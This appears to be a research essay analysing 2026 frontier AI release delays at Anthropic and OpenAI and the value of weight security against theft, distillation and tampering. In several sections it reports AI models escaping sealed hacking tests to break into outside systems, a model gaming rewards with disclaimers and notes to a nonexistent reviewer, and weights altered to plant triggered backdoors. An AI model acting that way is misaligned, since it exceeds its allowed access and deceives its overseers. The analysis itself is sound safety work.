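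Anthropic released the model without requiring its safeguards to be perfect. The company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside bug hunters found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic judged that any remaining jailbreak would be slow and costly enough for the company to detect before anyone used it widely.

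Anthropic also shortened the wait by making the filters broader than it wanted, since precise ones would have taken longer to build. Fable 5 passes requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Weight security is harder to speed up this way, because overly broad restrictions would affect the company's own researchers rather than a small share of customers' requests.

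Anthropic stated in the Mythos Preview system card that its decision to withhold the model didn't stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that hacking isn't one of the four dangers the policy covers. Anthropic can therefore delay a model over a danger it thinks is serious, even if the policy sets no threshold for that danger. But it could also have released Mythos Preview in April without breaking the policy.

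The 63 days probably overstate how long the safeguards alone delayed the release. Fable 5 is a separate, later model than Mythos Preview, with comparable or somewhat stronger capabilities, and Anthropic sells it for less than half the price. If, for example, Anthropic finished Fable 5 on 19 May and didn't want to sell the more expensive model widely, the safeguards would account for only the last 21 days. Anthropic hasn't said when Fable 5 was ready apart from the safeguards.

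#### Was Anthropic short of chips?

According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI told its investors that the delay was instead due to Anthropic's lack of computing power. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and wanted the investors' money, so its claim isn't strong evidence.

Anthropic's launch plan provides better evidence. The company included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for usage credits until it had enough capacity. Anthropic was clearly short of chips in June, but it released the model anyway and rationed it. This suggests that a shortage alone would have limited use of the model in April rather than prevented a release.

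Safety may have been the real reason for the delay, but the chip shortage could still have made waiting easier. A company that can't serve many more customers gives up less revenue by holding a model back.

### What OpenAI held back over Astra

OpenAI slowed down for two reasons within a few weeks, and only one was a test result. First, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed environment during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra wasn't involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since switched off an unnamed, unreleased model that played a key role.

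OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code, or using tools with internet access, on its research computers. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In early August, OpenAI's Michael Dalton told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Dalton spoke before the Astra announcement, in the same week.

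The second reason was Astra's test results:

- On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.
- On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still paused, and so was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run.
- On 28 August, OpenAI restarted that run.
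- On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.
- On 3 September, it began a phased release, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

The large run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it didn't directly delay the September release. It may have delayed the next model instead.

#### What the policy required

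OpenAI's rule for Critical models calls for a halt to development, but the company paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls.

This may still have complied with the policy. The halt lasts only until OpenAI *specifies* a standard, and it announced new controls on the same day as its finding. OpenAI would still need adequate safeguards during development, but it could decide what counted as adequate. The rule led to some delay, but it was much easier to satisfy than the words "halt further development" suggest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August.

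#### Was weight security part of it?

OpenAI's new requirements for Astra included stronger protection and encryption of its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them and paused workloads that didn't comply. Securing the weights could therefore have delayed some training or testing.

Weight security probably wasn't the main cause of the delay. OpenAI later wrote that its safeguards had to cover both malicious people using Astra and Astra taking harmful actions on its own. Most of the work it described was on isolating workloads, restricting network access, monitoring, and training the model to respect limits. Weight security would be the binding constraint if a workload met every other requirement and was waiting only for encryption, but OpenAI hasn't named one.

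To test whether its changes to the model had worked, OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that a model with no failures in tests like these isn't necessarily reliable elsewhere.

Some of the slowdown will outlast the pause. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the model use it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, the company could do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work. OpenAI said its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is evidence that companies will sometimes accept slower research, although OpenAI had just had an embarrassing incident and may have felt more pressure than usual.

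### The closest cases of a delay for weight security

No company appears to have announced that it held back a finished model only because someone might steal the weights. The closest case is Anthropic's postponement of training in November, partly for weight security. Anthropic also wanted time for other safety work, so it isn't clear whether training would have started sooner if the weights had already been secure.

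Six weeks is also much shorter than the delay of a year or more expected under the argument for security. In that time, Anthropic can't reach SL5, the level needed to resist the strongest states. It can fix some known weaknesses, so this is more like a pause for repairs.

#### Anthropic's security effort in spring 2026

Anthropic had already moved many people to security in the spring without announcing a delay to any model. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that could override other work, including research. Anthropic said it did this because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring, and it was adding computers quickly.

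Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

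The effort clearly delayed products, but it's harder to say whether it delayed a model. Product engineers mostly don't train models, so moving 150 of them is little evidence that a frontier model was delayed. The researchers matter more, but Anthropic hasn't said how many moved or for how long. If 10% of the people working on training moved to the effort for 12 weeks, and progress were proportional to the number of people, Anthropic would lose 1.2 weeks of progress. It would lose less if chips were the main limit, since training runs would continue without those people.

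Fable 5 came out while the effort was under way or just ending. Some of the researchers who moved were working on safeguards, so the effort may even have brought the release forward. At most, the effort seems to have slowed later models slightly.

This also differs from the security burden described in the companies' policies. Anthropic knew that its defences were falling behind, but instead of waiting, it kept training and using its models while its staff spent time improving the defences.

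### Faulty training tasks and models that broke out

Several other pauses had little to do with dangerous capabilities or theft. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and it was earning a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy and changed the tasks so that the model wouldn't learn these habits again.

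Anthropic's staff found these problems by watching how the model behaved in training, not by testing whether it could build a weapon or hack a bank. I would class the rollback as quality control, because a model that games its rewards is a worse product as well as a safety problem, and a company with no safety policy might have done the same.

The month-long freeze in April was similar but larger. Anthropic was adding training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also found that some training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the system and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Anthropic stopped changing the tasks but hasn't said that it stopped training, so the freeze shouldn't count as a month's delay to a model.

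The summer pauses were about containment. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth. Nobody stole model weights in any of them. Anthropic says the same outside partner had built all the tests involved. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

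Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some of the higher-risk tasks were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

These delays began with capability tests, but Anthropic stopped because the tests had become dangerous to run, not because of a test result. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the delays to capability evaluation. That danger could still make evaluation slower in future. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that the environment is sealed before every hacking test, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before they begin. Models that are better at hacking will need more careful checks, so part of the burden of containment will be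 longer testing.

#### The government order in June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned after 19 days, according to McCann (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic as saying the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Without those details, blaming the suspension on weak safeguards, weight security or anything else would be a guess. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have slowed research as well as sales, though Anthropic hasn't said whether it did.

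### Model 2 and the difference between release and development

In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using a model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. According to Zvi, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the gap is smaller than the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Axios reports that Anthropic uses both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. These uses can all help build the next model.

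Anthropic describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell. The model is therefore not a delayed release, and Anthropic isn't holding it back until safeguards or security are ready. Model 2 is still a clear case of a model contributing to frontier development without ever reaching the public.

Mythos Preview also contributed before the public had anything like it, since Anthropic's staff had it for 105 days before Fable 5 came out. If Anthropic had applied its more recent two-week wait before using a much stronger model for AI research, staff would still have had 91 days to use Mythos Preview before Fable 5's release.

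Holding back a release might speed up research for a while. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for research, and releasing a popular new model would force it to move a sixth of those to serving customers, leaving 50% for research. By delaying the release, it would have 20% more computing power for research. Over a longer period, the company would also lose revenue that could buy more chips, but I doubt this loss matters much for a nine-week delay at a company that investors are eager to fund.

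How much internal use speeds up development is less certain. In April, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large gains to factors other than AI doing research. By August, it saw signs that AI was accelerating its work. If that continues, release delays will become an even worse measure of delays to the frontier, because more of a model's influence on its successors will come from its use inside the company.

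### Why the dates are hard to interpret

A delay can only be measured against the original schedule, which companies rarely publish. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its finding about the model. If it had planned to release Astra on 20 August, the delay was 14 days, but if it had always planned on 3 September, there was no delay to the release date. OpenAI does say that it delayed parts of the release.

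The companies also decide what to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI account for every row in the table, which may just mean that they publish more than other developers. They also have mixed motives for citing safety. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes a company look responsible and advertises the model's power. A company that is short of chips or has a model that isn't selling well would also rather cite safety than disclose those problems.

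Even an honest company can easily lose track of which of several unfinished jobs held up a release, since a company can overlook even its own model breaking into someone else's systems. Anthropic's first search for such break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It didn't find a fourth, which had happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

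Delays to secure model weights are probably the easiest to miss. Postponing only the release does little to prevent theft, so a company worried about it has more reason to postpone training, and outsiders seldom know when training was supposed to start. Some short security delays may have gone unannounced. A delay of a year or more would be much harder to hide, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has gone nearly that long without releasing a stronger model.

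## How much protection secure weights would buy

Waiting a year for better security makes sense only if that security keeps a dangerous ability from rivals long enough to matter. A rival that can't steal a model's weights can still copy the model's answers, steal the research behind it or build an equally good model. If any of these would give the rival the same ability within a few months, there is little reason for a government to impose the wait or for a company to accept it.

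### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. A rival can collect those outputs by sending the stronger model a huge number of questions through the same interface customers use, so even SL5 security wouldn't stop distillation once the developer sold access to the model.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned that six Chinese companies were distilling US models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their AI development. According to the agencies, the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024,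 probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

Anthropic has published counts of more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million of the exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

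It is much less clear how much ability the copiers gained. The three agencies think distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

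Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, is more sceptical in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets. That is enough data to improve a model meaningfully, but Lambert doubts it was crucial. The best models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

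*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that copied answers mostly give a model a start on a new kind of problem. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without them. The author works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation, and so knows the technique well but has some reason to defend it.

An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) suggests that the benefit of training on another model's worked solutions depends greatly on the task. Training a small open model on worked solutions from three commercial models raised its score on school-level word problems from about 1% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%. On harder mathematics, the worked solutions brought it to between 12% and 16%, only slightly above the 11% it reached with final answers alone. A large model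 might learn more from the same material, so the result is weak evidence of how far a leading Chinese company could get.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to judge a real case. The three agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar accusation from OpenAI. But *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for such claims and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

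The dates support a middle view, in which Moonshot could have used exchanges with Fable 5 to refine a model late in training, but hardly to build one from scratch. Moonshot was promoting K3 at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. By then Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about 19 days, because of its suspension in June. At Alibaba's alleged rate, Moonshot could have collected about 12 million exchanges in that time.

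Some details in the agencies' warning also look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. DeepSeek updated V3 later, so it might have used them for that.

Distillation probably saves rivals months of work on particular skills without giving them the whole model. They can copy only a model they can query, so holding back a release protects against distillation, whereas better weight security doesn't. During the 63 days before Fable 5 came out, most outsiders had no Mythos-class model to copy. Rivals move quickly after a release. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. The agencies also recommend defences that wouldn't delay a model, such as subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive.

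### Research ideas are harder to lock up than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new model design, a better way to clean training data, and a way to run a finished model faster. With the help of 20 experts, they listed 44 ways these insights could leak.

Valuable ideas can take up far less data than a model's weights. Under the earlier cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a 2-terabyte model would take 200 days to copy. The code for a training system might run to 20,000 lines, or about 1 megabyte, which could be copied in 9 seconds. Some of the experts thought that even without the code, an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

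A company can keep its weights on a few machines, but it has to explain a new training method to the engineers who will use it. The experts thought all five grades of attacker, including amateurs, would find approaches through people highly feasible. Outsiders can also infer some ideas from a model's answers, speed or test scores. To protect its ideas from the strongest states, a company would have to divide its research into compartments, vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to disrupt daily work more than weight security does.

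Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model immediately, even if they could never have trained it. A stolen training method can improve every later model, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so it is most useful to companies already near the frontier. A thief can also learn some of a company's methods from its weights, so a company that wants to protect its ideas has to secure its weights first.

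Rivals may get many of the ideas without spying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that companies with the most computing power made many of the most notable discoveries, and that knowledge can spill over to companies with less. Those companies then avoid much of the cost of finding out what works.

### Open-weight models are a few months behind

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The time lag between these models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how soon everyone would have access to capabilities that a thief could steal today.

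In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so any single figure depends on the date.

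Other overall estimates are slightly higher. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a study of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. A model can therefore be close to the frontier overall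 but further behind in hacking, the ability that worries governments most.

Public benchmarks may also make the gap look too small. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable.

If an open-weight model would match a stolen one within three months, the theft gives the thief that level of capability about three months early. For hacking, the gap may be closer to six or seven months. On these figures alone, delaying a model by a year to prevent one theft does not seem worthwhile.

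### The most valuable models aren't public

Raschka compares only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Spies would probably want the strongest internal model, which distillers can't query and which may be months ahead of anything on sale. Their advantage is roughly

thief's head start = internal use before release + time until a rival matches the released model − time the theft takes.

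Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got the comparable Fable 5. If a rival then needed 93 days to match it, someone who stole Mythos Preview on the first day would have had a head start of 198 days, or about 28 weeks, which is about twice the public gap. The head start in hacking could be even longer. But Chinese companies may have better models than they publish, which would shorten the head start for a Chinese thief.

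The last term in the formula is a reason to value security that slows a theft without stopping it. If a cap on outgoing data stretched the copying to 200 days, a rival would have matched the model by the time the thief finished. If compression cut the copying time to 50 days, the thief would still have a head start of about 21 weeks. A company can install such a cap on its internal systems much sooner than it can build an SL5 data centre.

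A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. This is a serious problem while the stolen model is more capable than open-weight models, but people can also avoid safeguards by using open-weight models. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

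This weakens the case for both deployment safeguards and weight security. Both keep criminals from getting an ability only until someone publishes a model that has it and lacks safeguards. The extra months can still be valuable if defenders use them.

### A few months could be worth years of research

Three months matters much more if the stolen model can do AI research. Suppose a rival steals an automated researcher *g* weeks before it could have built one, and the model makes its research *m* times as fast. By the date it would otherwise have caught up, the rival has gained

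extra progress = *g* × *m* weeks of research at today's pace.

If the pace of progress doubles, a 13-week head start amounts to 26 weeks of progress at today's pace. If the pace rises tenfold, it amounts to 130 weeks, or two and a half years. The leader would speed up too, so stealing the weights wouldn't put the rival ahead, but it would keep the rival level with the leader instead of two and a half years behind.

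The thief needs enough chips to get this benefit. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at 14%. If both countries used the same share of their chips to run the same model, China could run about 19 copies for every 100 in the United States. China's research would probably speed up much less, because copies that propose experiments also need chips to carry them out.

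A shortage of chips does little to stop an intelligence agency from using a stolen model for hacking, because running one model against a few hundred targets takes far less computing power than automating a research company. The shortage therefore reduces the risk that a stolen model will be used to automate research more than the risk that it will be used for hacking.

Chips also limit what a rival can do with stolen ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year and the gain from better methods at threefold, which multiply to fifteenfold. If a rival knew every American method but had 5.3 times less computing power (74 ÷ 14), it would trail by

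ln(5.3) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.62 years,

or about seven months. Just Security gives the same figure for the average Chinese lag since 2023. This is partly luck, since a country's total computing power is a crude guide to what one company can use for training, but it suggests that stealing ideas wouldn't be enough to close the gap.

### Waiting alone could cost more than the theft

Suppose a company is 28 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and expects its weights to be stolen if it carries on. The theft would bring the rival level. If the company instead stops for 52 weeks to improve its security and the rival keeps going at full speed, the rival ends up 24 weeks ahead. Even certain theft would leave the company in a better position against its rival than the pause would.

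But the rival might not keep going at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), who both support slowing AI development, ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part obtained from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. Anthropic likewise says Chinese companies have stayed close by exploiting gaps in export controls and distilling American models.

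If American frontier models stop improving, distillers run out of better models to copy. If this halves the rival's speed, the rival makes only 26 weeks' worth of progress in the 52 weeks, and the company is 2 weeks ahead when it finishes its security work instead of 24 weeks behind. The case for a long wait depends heavily on the size of this slowdown, and nobody has a good estimate. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained through distillation.

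The example counts only one theft. A company with weak security could lose each new model and never regain a lead, however quickly it works. Good security also protects every later model, so its benefit is greater than the 28 weeks saved on the first. That is a strong reason to build it, though a company can do much of that work while it continues to develop models.

### Tampering doesn't depend on who is ahead

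Weight security also stops people from altering a model. A spy or disloyal employee who could change the weights might train the model to insert flaws into certain code, or to favour one government when it recognises a particular phrase. Customers would receive the altered model from a company they trusted. If the company used the altered model for research, that model might also help corrupt the next one.

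Open-weight competition does not reduce this danger. Even if everyone could download an equally capable model, a bank or an army would still need to know that its own copy was sound. The danger probably grows as companies give their models more work and check less of it themselves.

Preventing theft and preventing tampering require some of the same controls, but not all of them. A cap on outgoing data does little to stop someone from putting altered weights in. Two-person approval, records of every change, and checks that a model's outputs come from the right weights are more useful against tampering, and Anthropic has shown that checks of this kind can run during normal work. The risk of tampering therefore strengthens the case for good security now, but not necessarily for a year's pause to isolate a whole research network.

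### What would change the case for waiting

The most useful evidence would be what happens to Chinese models when American companies slow down. Anthropic's postponement of training in November is a poor test because it may last only six weeks and other American companies kept releasing models.

| Finding | Effect on the case for waiting |
|---|---|
| Chinese progress slows sharply when American companies hold back new models | Stronger, because a lead would survive a longer wait |
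| Rivals' unreleased models are only weeks behind the best American internal models | Weaker, because theft would give them little |
| AI multiplies the pace of research even when chips are scarce | Much stronger, because a short head start would be worth years |
| Important research ideas already leak to rivals that have plenty of chips | Weaker, because those rivals could soon build a similar model |
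| Simple controls can slow a theft until the model is no longer ahead | Weaker for a long wait, but stronger for installing those controls immediately |
| Someone has secretly altered a frontier model | Stronger, at least until the company can check its models for changes |
| Other leading developers will verifiably wait too | Stronger, because waiting would cost much less of a lead |
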